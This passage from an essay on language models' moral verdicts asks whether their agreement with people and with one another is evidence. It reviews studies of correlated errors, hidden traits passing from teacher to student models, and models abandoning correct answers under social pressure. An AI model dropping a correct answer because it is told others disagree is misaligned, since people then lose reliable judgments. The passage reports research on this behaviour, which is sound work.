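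Huemer argues against sceptics that if a lack of agreement would be evidence against objective moral facts, then agreement must be evidence for them. Hassan denies this symmetry and thinks the mere possibility of arational explanations is enough to undermine the argument. That goes too far, because the strength of the evidence depends on how probable those explanations are. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that moral views would converge if people can recognise moral truths, and a 60 percent chance that they would converge through power, imitation or shared emotions if people can't. Convergence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, in favour of the claim that people can recognise moral truths. For a failure to converge, the ratio would be 0.1 / 0.4, or one quarter. So convergence can be evidence, as Huemer says, but much weaker evidence than a failure to converge would have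 been.

To get a higher ratio, we would need to know why particular people changed their minds, and Hassan rightly asks for a real history of morality. Historians could look for people who gave up a profitable practice before anyone forced them to, or for views that outlasted the government that imposed them. Such findings would favour reasoning over pressure as the explanation, though not conclusively, since people can also keep a view out of habit. Hassan's argument covers only ordinary people, not moral philosophers. Most writing from both groups records what people came to believe much better than why, and language models learn from that writing.

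## What language models share with one another and with people

Language models can inherit people's assumptions along with their verdicts, and they can also pick up assumptions from one another. If every leading model condemns the doctor who deceived the cancer patient, how much their agreement adds to what people already think depends on where in training the verdict came from and how often models make the same mistakes.

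### Where a verdict can come from

Developers take much of the text for their base models from the same public sources. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families with their finished versions. It looked for patterns of activity inside each network that marked the five concerns of moral foundations theory, which are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. All seven base models already distinguished all five. Later training adjusted the patterns differently in different families. For example, it made care more distinct in one Llama model and all five concerns less distinct in one Qwen model. But a network can distinguish cruelty from betrayal without tending to condemn either, so a model may get its moral categories from the base model's text and its verdicts from later training.

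Biases in the pretraining text can survive later training. Preference training often relies on a reward model, which is trained to score answers as the raters would. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Google's open Gemma models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the preference data. Two companies might therefore get different verdicts from their models even if they hired the same raters, and replacing the raters might not remove a bias that came from the text.

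Developers also train models on answers that other models wrote. A student model trained on a teacher's answers to moral questions will pick up some of the teacher's verdicts. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies a less obvious way for traits to spread. Experimenters gave a teacher model some trait, such as a favourite colour, and had it produce sequences of numbers. Students trained on the numbers often became more likely to show the same trait or a related one. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole network. If that is right, the effect matters less for models trained in other ways. These experiments mostly concern things like colours and cats, and it is unclear whether a moral view, such as one about lying to patients, could spread this way.

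People influence a finished model by writing example answers and by rating the model's own answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that, in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, the example answers did most to set a model's positions on questions of value. Standard preference training changed those positions little, although it could reshape them when the preferred and rejected answers clearly differed in values. The influence may also vary by topic. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three small base models further, in several ways, using one each from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. Their party-political preferences ended up almost equally strong on questions the training covered, at about 35 on the study's scale, but were weaker and less similar in strength on other questions, at 19 to 26.

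Finally, some developers write down how a model should behave and train it accordingly. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its public description of this kind, the Model Spec, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as the model being truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about. Since this covers only the model's own statements, a verdict against the doctor would more likely come from the agency value, which is about strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, because the lie took choices away from the patient.

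Comparing OpenAI's models from before and after the change would be a weak test of this, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new document similar to the old one philosophically and practically. A written principle also leaves room for interpretation. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), six models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI applied the same principles to the same data. Pairs of models agreed about 83 percent of the time on whether a principle applied. When both judged that it did, they agreed on the result about 72 percent of the time.

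The table shows what we would expect if only one of these influences had produced the verdict on the doctor.

| Only influence | Who would share the verdict | A further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Base models from every developer that used similar text | The finished models lean no further than their base models |
| Another model's answers | The student and its teacher, more than other models with similar text | The student also shares the teacher's oddities, such as an unusual phrase |
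| Example answers and raters | Finished models shaped by people with similar views, but not their base models | The lean is strongest on the kinds of question that these people covered |
| A written rule | Models trained under the rule, whatever text they learned from | The verdict follows the rule's wording, even where its purpose doesn't apply |

Real verdicts probably come from several of these at once. One company's rule can't explain why its competitors' models agree, unless the competitors have similar rules or trained their models on its models' answers. Shared training text could explain agreement between companies' models, and also why the models agree with people.

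### The same wrong answers

When questions have known answers, researchers can measure how often models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed two sets of answers to multiple-choice questions from public leaderboards. One, from the AI company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, from Stanford's Helm project, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. This excludes agreement that arises because both models are right.

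| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer picked the same wrong answer more than 99.8 percent of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm, after allowing for accuracy and, where known, design. Accuracy made a larger difference on Helm. More accurate models made fewer mistakes but shared a larger fraction of them, and the rate of shared wrong answers was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

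Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and treated their own ratings as the right answers. The models' errors were again highly correlated, and again more so for accurate models, but this time coming from the same company made no clear difference.

Models can appear to share errors for reasons other than common training. A multiple-choice question often has one tempting wrong answer, which even unrelated sources would pick more often than chance. And where the answer key is mistaken, models that seem to share an error may be right. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for mistaken keys in a study of rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5 percent of the questions as possibly having a bad key, but removing them changed the models'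 average shared error by only about 5 percent. The effect of tempting answers is harder to rule out. If every model favors an answer because it is comforting or severe, their agreement on it is weak evidence, whether that bias comes from their training or from the question itself.

Newer models have replaced most of those on the two leaderboards, but studies from 2026 find much the same thing. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The majority answer among 15 models was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though nearly every question was answered correctly by at least one model.

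People's errors seem to be less correlated than those of language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. Kohli found that nine models were equivalent to little more than two independent ones, whereas the effective number of independent people was 4.0 to 5.8 on three sets of questions. Kohli's comparison may make people look slightly more independent than they are, because the human annotators' majority answer was also counted as the correct one.

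### Whether a different developer helps

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that asking models from different companies gives more independent verdicts, but more recent work suggests that this helps less than one would hope.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models from five families on claims that were either true or false. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept a false claim is

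p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

The rate at which two models make the same error is the rate we would expect if their errors were independent, plus an amount due to correlation. Using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Suppose each of two models accepts 20 percent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8 percent of them, and with 0.26, both accept 8.2 percent. If each model accepts only 15 percent of false claims, the shared errors fall to 6.8 percent even at the higher correlation. So choosing more accurate models can be better than choosing more varied ones. In the study's data, shared errors were lower across families than within them with one kind of classifier (8.9 versus 9.8 percent) but higher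 with another (8.9 versus 8.4 percent).

Two smaller studies found similar results. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and the larger of two Qwen models made more similar errors than the two Qwen models did. The differences in that experiment came from pairing a model that was reluctant to commit itself with a decisive one.

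Measuring how different two models are may be better than going by their names. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. A file-compression program can store two texts in less space together than apart if they share patterns. Tieman and Markou used this to measure how differently two models write, after removing the effects of length and of which characters the models use. Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on each of ten unrelated tests, although the association was modest (average correlation about −0.22). Groups of five models chosen for these differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than other groups of similar ability.

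### Shared error without an answer key

Researchers can't repeat any of these measurements directly for moral verdicts, because nobody has an answer key. Kim and colleagues' measure is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions, because two models that are both wrong about whether the doctor acted wrongly must have given the same answer. Their rate of agreement when both are wrong is therefore always 100 percent.

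Counting how often models agree doesn't help much either. Suppose two equally accurate models give the same verdict on 90 percent of a set of cases. They differ on the other 10 percent, so each errs alone on 5 percent. They could agree this often without ever erring together, or while both being wrong in a quarter of the cases, which would make each model wrong 30 percent of the time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that even in science and mathematics, agreement among a model's repeated answers was only a weak to moderate guide to whether the majority answer was right. It was least useful for the most consistent of the leading models.

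One substitute is to measure shared errors in a neighbouring field where the right answers are known. Law seems the closest, since it also involves applying norms to cases. Forecasting is another option, because its questions are eventually resolved. Two models that often err together about law may well do so about medical ethics. But some faults could be specific to ethics. For example, a model can interpret a statute correctly and still judge lying too strictly.

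Another approach is to treat people's judgments as the answer key, as Kim and colleagues did with résumés. This shows where models differ from people in the same way. It can't reveal faults that models share with people, which are likely to be common when models learn from human text.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a substitute that needs no key at all. They give a model two claims of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both is certainly wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they certainly share an error, and the rate at which this happens is a minimum for how often they share errors. One could do the same with "the doctor acted wrongly" and "the doctor did not act wrongly", asking about each in a separate conversation. (Pairs like "better" and "worse" would not do, because two acts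 may be equally bad.)

The test misses an error when a model consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for models' tendency to say yes, contradictions in the models' answers revealed between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors. If every model had learned too strict a view of lying, they would all accept that the doctor acted wrongly and reject the opposite, and the test would find no contradiction.

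Tieman and Markou's measure also needs no answer key for the questions we care about, because it uses answers to unrelated prompts. But none of their ten tests covered moral judgment, so using the measure in ethics would mean assuming that models which err differently about mathematics and science also err differently about right and wrong.

### How far models' moral judgments differ

Even without an answer key, researchers can compare models' moral judgments with one another and with people's. For *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 116 short scenes to 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. In one scene a student copies a classmate's exam answers, and in another an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did. The models rated each act from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong", and Kirgis compared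 their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans.

Models and people broadly agreed about which kinds of violation were worse. But on average the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The gap was largest for loyalty, particularly among OpenAI's models. Models from the same company tended to resemble each other, and for nearly every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings. Given these results, models and people might disagree more about a nurse who keeps quiet out of loyalty to the doctor than about the doctor's lie.

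Kirgis calls the findings preliminary. The study used few questions, usually with ten answers per model to each, and only one human sample. The results also don't show which stage of training caused the differences, though Kirgis suggests that models may give loyalty less weight because it often conflicts with honesty, which companies train for directly. The newest models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their makers have since replaced. Even if models continue to drift away from people, the drift could be an improvement or a growing shared fault.

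*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite, that models are nearly identical. The researchers turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice questions in which each option expressed a different value, such as security or benevolence. They tested five American models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick) and five Chinese ones (Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6 and GLM 4.5), and measured how often each model chose each of ten values. The correlation between any two models' profiles was at least 0.99, whereas correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which draws on the World Values Survey, also reports a common core of values in advanced models.

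Two models can choose benevolence equally often without choosing it in the same cases. Correlations also ignore differences in level, so a model that rated every act one point more harshly than another would still correlate with it perfectly. This is probably why Kirgis found differences and Huang and colleagues found hardly any. The contrast between models and people is also somewhat exaggerated. Each person answered about 107 questions, so chance alone could easily move the share of their answers that favored a value by three percentage points, while most models answered all 15,000. The average human profile also correlated with the average model profile at 0.99.

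For the doctor's case we need agreement on particular verdicts. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 moral scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the five models' agreement was 0.78. They were unanimous on 79 scenarios and divided on 21. Agreement on those 21 was only 0.08, partly because Madur selected them for the models' disagreement. When the models used a light reasoning setting instead of answering at once, agreement on the disputed scenarios rose, but perhaps only by chance.

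Agreement varies with the models as well as the cases. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen 2.5's agreement with the other models was only 0.32 to 0.44 on a similar scale. How much we learn from models agreeing about ethics also depends on which cases they agree on. Unanimity about torturing animals adds little to what we already believed, and the models may be split on the questions where we most want help.

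In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) tested how acceptable models considered things like divorce or bribery to be in each country. They compared the results with the World Values Survey, which covered 19 issues in 55 countries, and a Pew survey, which covered eight issues in 39. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the two surveys at about 0.5 and 0.6, and Llama 2 70B's at −0.3 and −0.6. Three versions of GPT-2 gave similar scores, as did GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but the scores of some Qwen models correlated weakly or negatively with those of Falcon and Gemma models.

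This is good evidence that models need not all repeat the same moral text in the same way. However, most of the models are old or small, and newer ones may be more alike. Mohammadi and colleagues also had to get scores from OpenAI's models by a different method, and they warn against comparing those scores directly with the rest. More importantly, many of their prompts were about what people in a country believe. A model may correctly predict that most people in a country would excuse the doctor, yet condemn the doctor in its own judgment.

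### The same verdict on different grounds

Models and people may agree on a verdict but give different reasons for it. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tested this with 500 items, 100 from each of five domains: everyday morality, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and virtues. Three people from a pool of five judged each item, as did three leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) and four smaller ones from the Gemma family or based on it. Newer versions have since replaced the three leading models.

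The leading models matched the majority of the annotators on 88 to 89 percent of items. Two annotators agreed with each other on about 88 percent, though matching a majority is easier than matching one person. Two leading models agreed with each other on 91 percent.

In the first three domains, people and models also chose their grounds from a fixed list. The table's figure for principles is the number of principles both sources chose divided by the number either chose. The figure in the other two rows is the share of items on which both sources chose the same ground.

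| Grounds | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday morality | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles, duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| What is wrong with the excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Grounds in justice cases | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

People and models agree less on the reasons for their moral verdicts than on the verdicts themselves, but the same is true among people. On principles for duties and excuses, two people overlap barely more than a person and a model do. The models stand out more for how closely they resemble each other than for how much they differ from people.

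Models and people also differ systematically. In one item, someone says they needn't pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across the items on duties, people most often chose "irrelevant", at 38 percent, whereas the models chose "morally wrong" more than half the time. The models also mentioned promises much less often than people did. In everyday cases, the leading models mentioned disrespect more often, while people more often mentioned dishonesty and broken promises.

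This difference in reasons could make the agreement stronger evidence. If people condemn the doctor because he broke the patient's trust and models condemn him because he treated her disrespectfully, they might have reached the same verdict separately, and a mistake about trust need not produce a mistake about respect. But the agreement could also be shallow, because the models may have learned which acts people condemn and then supplied a reason that sounds suitable.

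The first reading holds only if the stated reasons actually lead to the verdicts. Machidon and colleagues explicitly say that a model's stated reasons are not evidence of this. Madur found that switching on light reasoning changed the ethical theory a model named, such as utilitarianism, in 9 to 19 percent of scenarios, but changed its verdict in only 1 to 9 percent. That would make sense if the model reached its verdict first, or if it really did use different theories and they happened to agree, as ethical theories often do.

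Other facts about the study favour the shallow reading. The items came unaltered from ETHICS, a public collection from 2021, so some models' training data may have included them with the original answers. Companies also train models to give answers that people approve of, so models are likely to agree with people even without a separate route to the same judgments. The leading models' grounds are so similar that three models may provide little more than one separate route. The annotators had a broadly Central European background, so their grounds may not be typical of people elsewhere.

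The two readings make different predictions about cases where the grounds lead to different verdicts. Suppose someone says they needn't pay cash at the toll booth because the car they stole has a prepaid pass. The theft is still wrong, but the pass does make cash unnecessary. A person who asks whether the excuse is relevant should accept it, and a model that responds to anything shady should reject it. If models accepted such excuses as readily as people do, the difference in grounds would look like a difference in wording. If they rejected them, the earlier agreement would have depended on which cases the researchers chose. One of Machidon and colleagues' items hints at the second result. A man who sold a customer a nice truck says he deserves to be well advertised in return. All the annotators found this reasonable, but the leading models did not, and seemed to require a more formal entitlement.

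A rough calculation shows how much depends on the choice between the readings. Suppose people condemn a guilty doctor with probability 0.8 and an innocent one with probability 0.2, and so would a model that reached its verdict separately. A shallow model simply repeats the people's verdict. If d is the probability that the model's route is separate, the likelihood ratio when both condemn is

LR = 0.8 × (1 − d + 0.8d) / [0.2 × (1 − d + 0.2d)]

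The people's verdict alone has a ratio of 4. Adding the model's verdict raises the ratio to 16 if we are sure the routes are separate, to 6 if there is a 50% chance that they are, and to about 4.6 if the chance is 20%.

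## Choosing and varying sources to test a moral verdict

We can't tell what produced a model's verdict from the verdict alone, but we can learn more by changing something and asking again. The easiest thing to change is how we phrase the question.

### Changing the question

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. A separate model rewrote the posts in eleven ways, producing nearly 30,000 altered versions. Some rewrites changed a trivial detail, while others told the story from a different point of view or added a remark such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5, all since replaced) then judged whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one. For some of the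 posts, the researchers also changed only the instructions given to the models.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same question again) | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial detail | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark | 10.8% |
| The point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation first, verdict second | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions and no fixed choices | 55% |

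Trivial details therefore made no more difference than asking again. Some of the changes due to point of view may be reasonable, since retelling a story in the third person can alter who seems responsible. The changes that came from moving the same instructions to another message are harder to defend, because the position of the instructions can't matter morally. The 55 percent figure is less certain, because another model sorted the free answers into categories, and two people doing the same sorting agreed only 66 percent of the time. But the shift was large. Models blamed the narrator alone in 38 percent of cases when they had to give a verdict first, and in 9 percent when they could answer freely.

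Verdicts changed most in close cases. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's wish for a cup of tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody, but three of the four blamed him when the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." By contrast, verdicts that blamed only the other person changed 8.9 percent of the time. Models built to reason at length before answering were not clearly more consistent, and changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts when the format of the question changed.

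### Pushing a model towards the right or the wrong answer

A model may also change its verdict because someone tells it what others think. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine models on factual and moral questions with two possible answers. The moral questions came from ETHICS, the public collection that Machidon and colleagues also used, and its labels served as the right answers. Each model first answered without pressure, then saw the question again under a note that gave no reasons but claimed, for example, that leading experts or nearly all respondents had chosen a particular option.

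The harmful rate is how often a model abandons a right answer when the note favours the wrong one. The beneficial rate is how often it corrects a wrong answer when the note favours the right one. The compliance asymmetry is the beneficial rate divided by the harmful rate, and it is above 1 if a model follows good advice more readily than bad.

With strongly worded notes, the beneficial rate averaged 40.2 percent and the harmful rate 31.8 percent on factual questions, compared with 36.8 and 37.1 percent on moral questions. The models' individual asymmetries averaged 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell helpful moral pressure from harmful pressure.

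That conclusion seems too strong, because before any pressure the models' moral answers matched the labels only 50.3 percent of the time, about the same as coin tosses. Both rates measure how often a model abandons its first answer when a note favours the other one, and they differ only in whether the first answer was right. If first answers are right only by chance, the right and wrong ones are random samples from the same set, and the model should abandon them equally often. We would then expect an asymmetry near 1, however the model responds to good advice.

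The low starting accuracy is also odd. GPT-4o matched the labels 48.6 percent of the time, and accuracy was only about 51 percent even on the moral questions where at least seven of the nine models gave the same first answer. By contrast, the leading models in Machidon and colleagues' study agreed with human annotators on nearly nine in ten items from the same collection. Turning the items into a choice between A and B may have led many models to favour the same letter. Since A was the right answer half the time, that would produce both wide agreement and chance accuracy.

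Under strong pressure, GPT-4o-mini changed 68 percent of its correct moral answers, and Llama 3.1 70B changed about 10 percent. Asking the models to reason briefly first raised the average harmful rate from 37 to 51 percent. Telling them not to conform to outside opinion lowered it to 16 percent, but the beneficial rate fell almost as far, to 17 percent. So anyone who wants several models' verdicts on the doctor should collect them all before showing any model the others' answers.

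### What a stable verdict rules out

Suppose a model condemns the doctor who deceived the cancer patient, and we think there is a 50 percent chance that it recognised a wrong, a 30 percent chance that its training made it condemn any false reassurance, and a 20 percent chance that the verdict was an accident of wording. We then reword the case ten times, and the model condemns the doctor every time. If this result had a 95 percent chance under either of the first two explanations and a 5 percent chance under the third, the probability of an accident of wording drops to about 1 percent. The probability of recognition rises to 62 percent and that of trained bias to 37 percent, so the odds between them are still 5 to 3.

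Irrelevant changes can't alter those odds, because a bias from training affects every version, but relevant changes sometimes can. If the patient had asked the doctor not to give her bad news, many people would judge a vague answer less harshly, and a model that still condemns it just as severely is probably applying a fixed rule. If the model is more lenient, the result is less informative, since the model could have learned the exception from the same text as the rule.

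Epidemiologists make a similar distinction. In *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) describe several statistical techniques that adjust for differences between groups of people. They consider it useful to run several of these on the same data, but they don't count this as triangulation. If the data omit an important difference between the groups, all the techniques will probably give the same wrong answer. Rewording a question for one AI model has the same limitation.

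### Methods that err in opposite directions

Lawlor and colleagues say that triangulation should ideally combine methods whose biases push the result up with methods whose biases push it down. They ask researchers to write down the expected direction of each bias where they can.

One of their examples is whether breastfeeding makes children slimmer later on. In Britain, breastfed children tend to have a lower body mass index. But better-off British mothers breastfeed more, and their children may be slimmer for other reasons. In five studies from poorer countries, wealthier mothers breastfed no more than others, or breastfed less, and breastfeeding was not linked to body mass index. A trial in Belarus randomly assigned 17,046 mothers to either a programme that encouraged breastfeeding or ordinary care. The programme changed how mothers fed their babies, but made no difference to the children's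 body mass index at six or eleven.

Lawlor and colleagues also looked at outcomes that breastfeeding could not plausibly affect. In one British study, families who had breastfed were less likely to report pigeons getting into their homes and more likely to report mice. The link with pigeons was as strong as the link with obesity. Since breastfeeding doesn't keep out pigeons, some other difference between the families must explain that link, and it could explain the link with obesity too. Nearly all the evidence pointed to no meaningful effect on obesity.

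The same kind of comparison can also provide evidence for an effect. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* (Treur, Lukas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of breastfeeding and children's cognitive development. Breastfed children did better on intelligence tests in both Britain and Brazil, although breastfeeding was more common among families of higher social position in Britain and lower social position in Brazil. Social position is therefore a poor explanation for the result in both countries.

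A made-up example shows how much opposite biases can help. Suppose two sources judge the doctor, and each has a 20 percent chance of a bias that fixes its verdict. Otherwise each is right 80 percent of the time. If both condemn the doctor, the likelihood ratio is

- 3.1 if one shared bias would make both condemn,
- 5.4 if each has a separate bias towards condemning,
- 9.3 if one source's bias is towards condemning and the other's is towards excusing.

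The last figure is the highest because a bias towards excusing can't explain a condemnation. But if sources with opposite biases each give the verdict their bias favours, the ratio is exactly 1, and we learn nothing about the doctor.

### Several traits and several methods

Two psychological tests can agree because both measure something other than what they are meant to measure. To address this problem, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* gives an example in which the methods are ratings by parents, other children and teachers. Two methods' measurements of the same trait should correlate, and more strongly than their measurements of different traits. If a teacher's ratings of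 a child's honesty and cleverness are nearly identical, the teacher may just be reporting how much they like the child.

Campbell and Fiske applied this test to ratings of trainee clinical psychologists on five traits, made by staff, teammates and the trainees themselves. Assertiveness passed because different raters' judgments of it matched more closely than judgments of assertiveness and any other trait, even when the same rater had made both.

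Most studies of moral agreement include only one kind of question, so they can't be used for this check. We could ask a language model and a panel of patients to rate forty versions of the doctor's story twice, once for how wrong the deception was and once for how cold the doctor seemed. Suppose the two sources' wrongness ratings correlate at 0.6. If the model's wrongness ratings also correlate at 0.8 with its own coldness ratings and at 0.6 with the panel's coldness ratings, the agreement may only show that both sources rate the same doctors unfavorably, whatever the question. We would have better evidence of agreement about wrongness if those last two correlations were near 0.2. They need not be zero, because coldness may be part of what makes some lies wrong.

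### Weighting models by ancestry

Climate scientists often average the projections of dozens of models, but many research centres borrow code from one another, so a simple average counts some ideas several times. One common scheme gives model i a weight proportional to

exp(−Dᵢ² / σ_D²) / [1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ² / σ_S²)]

Dᵢ is the distance between model i's output and climate observations. Sᵢⱼ is the distance between the outputs of models i and j, and the sum runs over all the other models. The two σ values set how quickly the weights change with distance. A model gains weight by matching the observations and loses weight by resembling other models. Three identical models that resemble no others each have a denominator of 3, so together they count as one.

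Lukas Brunner and colleagues used this scheme in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence* (2020). With very high emissions, the weighting lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century, compared with 1995–2014, from 4.1 to 3.7 °C. This was mainly because some of the models that projected the most warming matched past observations poorly, not because they were copies of one another.

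In ethics we have no observations to put in the top half of the formula, so we can use only the bottom half. That half could still stop a panel from giving three votes to three models that learned from the same teacher model. But accurate sources also resemble one another. If we measured similarity by moral verdicts, two models that both judged deception correctly would lose weight for agreeing. We would do better to use known ancestry, or similarity on unrelated prompts, as Tieman and Markou did.

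### A test of the verdict on the doctor

Suppose two models from one company have condemned the doctor, and we want to know why. Treur and colleagues advise researchers to define the question first, then draw a diagram of the possible causes, choose methods with different biases, and write down what result each method should give if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. They recommend publishing this plan before the analysis, so that nobody can adjust the expectations to suit the results.

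Our question is whether it was wrong for this doctor to tell this patient, who had asked, that her cancer had not spread. The table lists some rival explanations of the two verdicts, each with a source that lacks the suspected cause.

| Rival explanation | Source that lacks the cause | If it condemns | If it excuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's rules or raters | The same models' base model | The verdict doesn't need the company's later training | That training may have produced the verdict |
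| Something else peculiar to the company | Another developer's model | The cause is not peculiar to one company | The companies differ in some way that matters |
| Modern writing on medical ethics | A model trained only on text from before about 1960 | Modern medical ethics isn't needed | Modern text may be the cause, or older text may have its own bias |
| Local custom | A survey where families often keep a diagnosis from the patient | Respondents went against their own custom | Little, since custom would explain it |
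| A common intuition against lying | A theory that counts only well-being | The lie does harm, even if lying is not bad in itself | The intuition may have produced the other verdicts |

The third and fourth sources probably lean towards excusing the doctor, while the first two models may lean towards condemning them, so the design includes biases in both directions. We should settle on one version of the theory before working out its verdict, so that nobody can pick a version to get the answer they want. We also need facts, such as how patients fare when doctors deceive them, and these should not come from the models under test.

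We can add a case like the pigeons, in which the suspected cause is present but the wrong is absent. Treur and colleagues call this a negative control. To find out whether smoking in pregnancy causes depression in the child, they would also look at the father's smoking, which can't affect the womb directly but tends to go with the same family circumstances. In the doctor's case, the patient could ask whether her family is planning a birthday party, and the doctor could lie to keep the surprise. If a model condemns this lie as severely as the one about the cancer, it is probably responding only to the fact that the doctor lied.

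The next table illustrates these expectations with made-up numbers. Each number is the chance that a source condemns the doctor, given what produced the first two verdicts. To keep the table small, "modern norms" covers both modern medical writing and local custom, and "company training" covers the first two rows of the previous table.

| Source | Models recognised a wrong | Company training | Modern norms | General dislike of lying |
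|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Another developer's model | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Model trained on old text | 40% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Survey | 50% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Theory of well-being | 70% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

None of these figures is close to 0 or 100 percent, so no source meets Schupbach's condition that a new test be nearly decisive. Together, the sources can still provide substantial evidence. If their errors are independent under each explanation, we can multiply the chances in each column together and by the starting probability, then rescale the resulting row to add up to 100 percent.

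| Result | Recognised a wrong | Company training | Modern norms | Dislike of lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 40% | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| All five condemn | 77% | 1% | 5% | 16% |
| All but the base model condemn | 74% | 5% | 5% | 16% |
| All but the theory condemn | 49% | 2% | 12% | 37% |
| Only the base model and the other developer's model condemn | 20% | 10% | 54% | 15% |

In the last row, the chance that the first models recognised a wrong has halved because the other three sources excused the doctor. Modern norms are now the leading explanation for the first models' verdict. A careless investigator might still report this pattern as success, since four models from two companies agree. The doctor may still have acted wrongly, because a verdict that came from modern norms can be correct.

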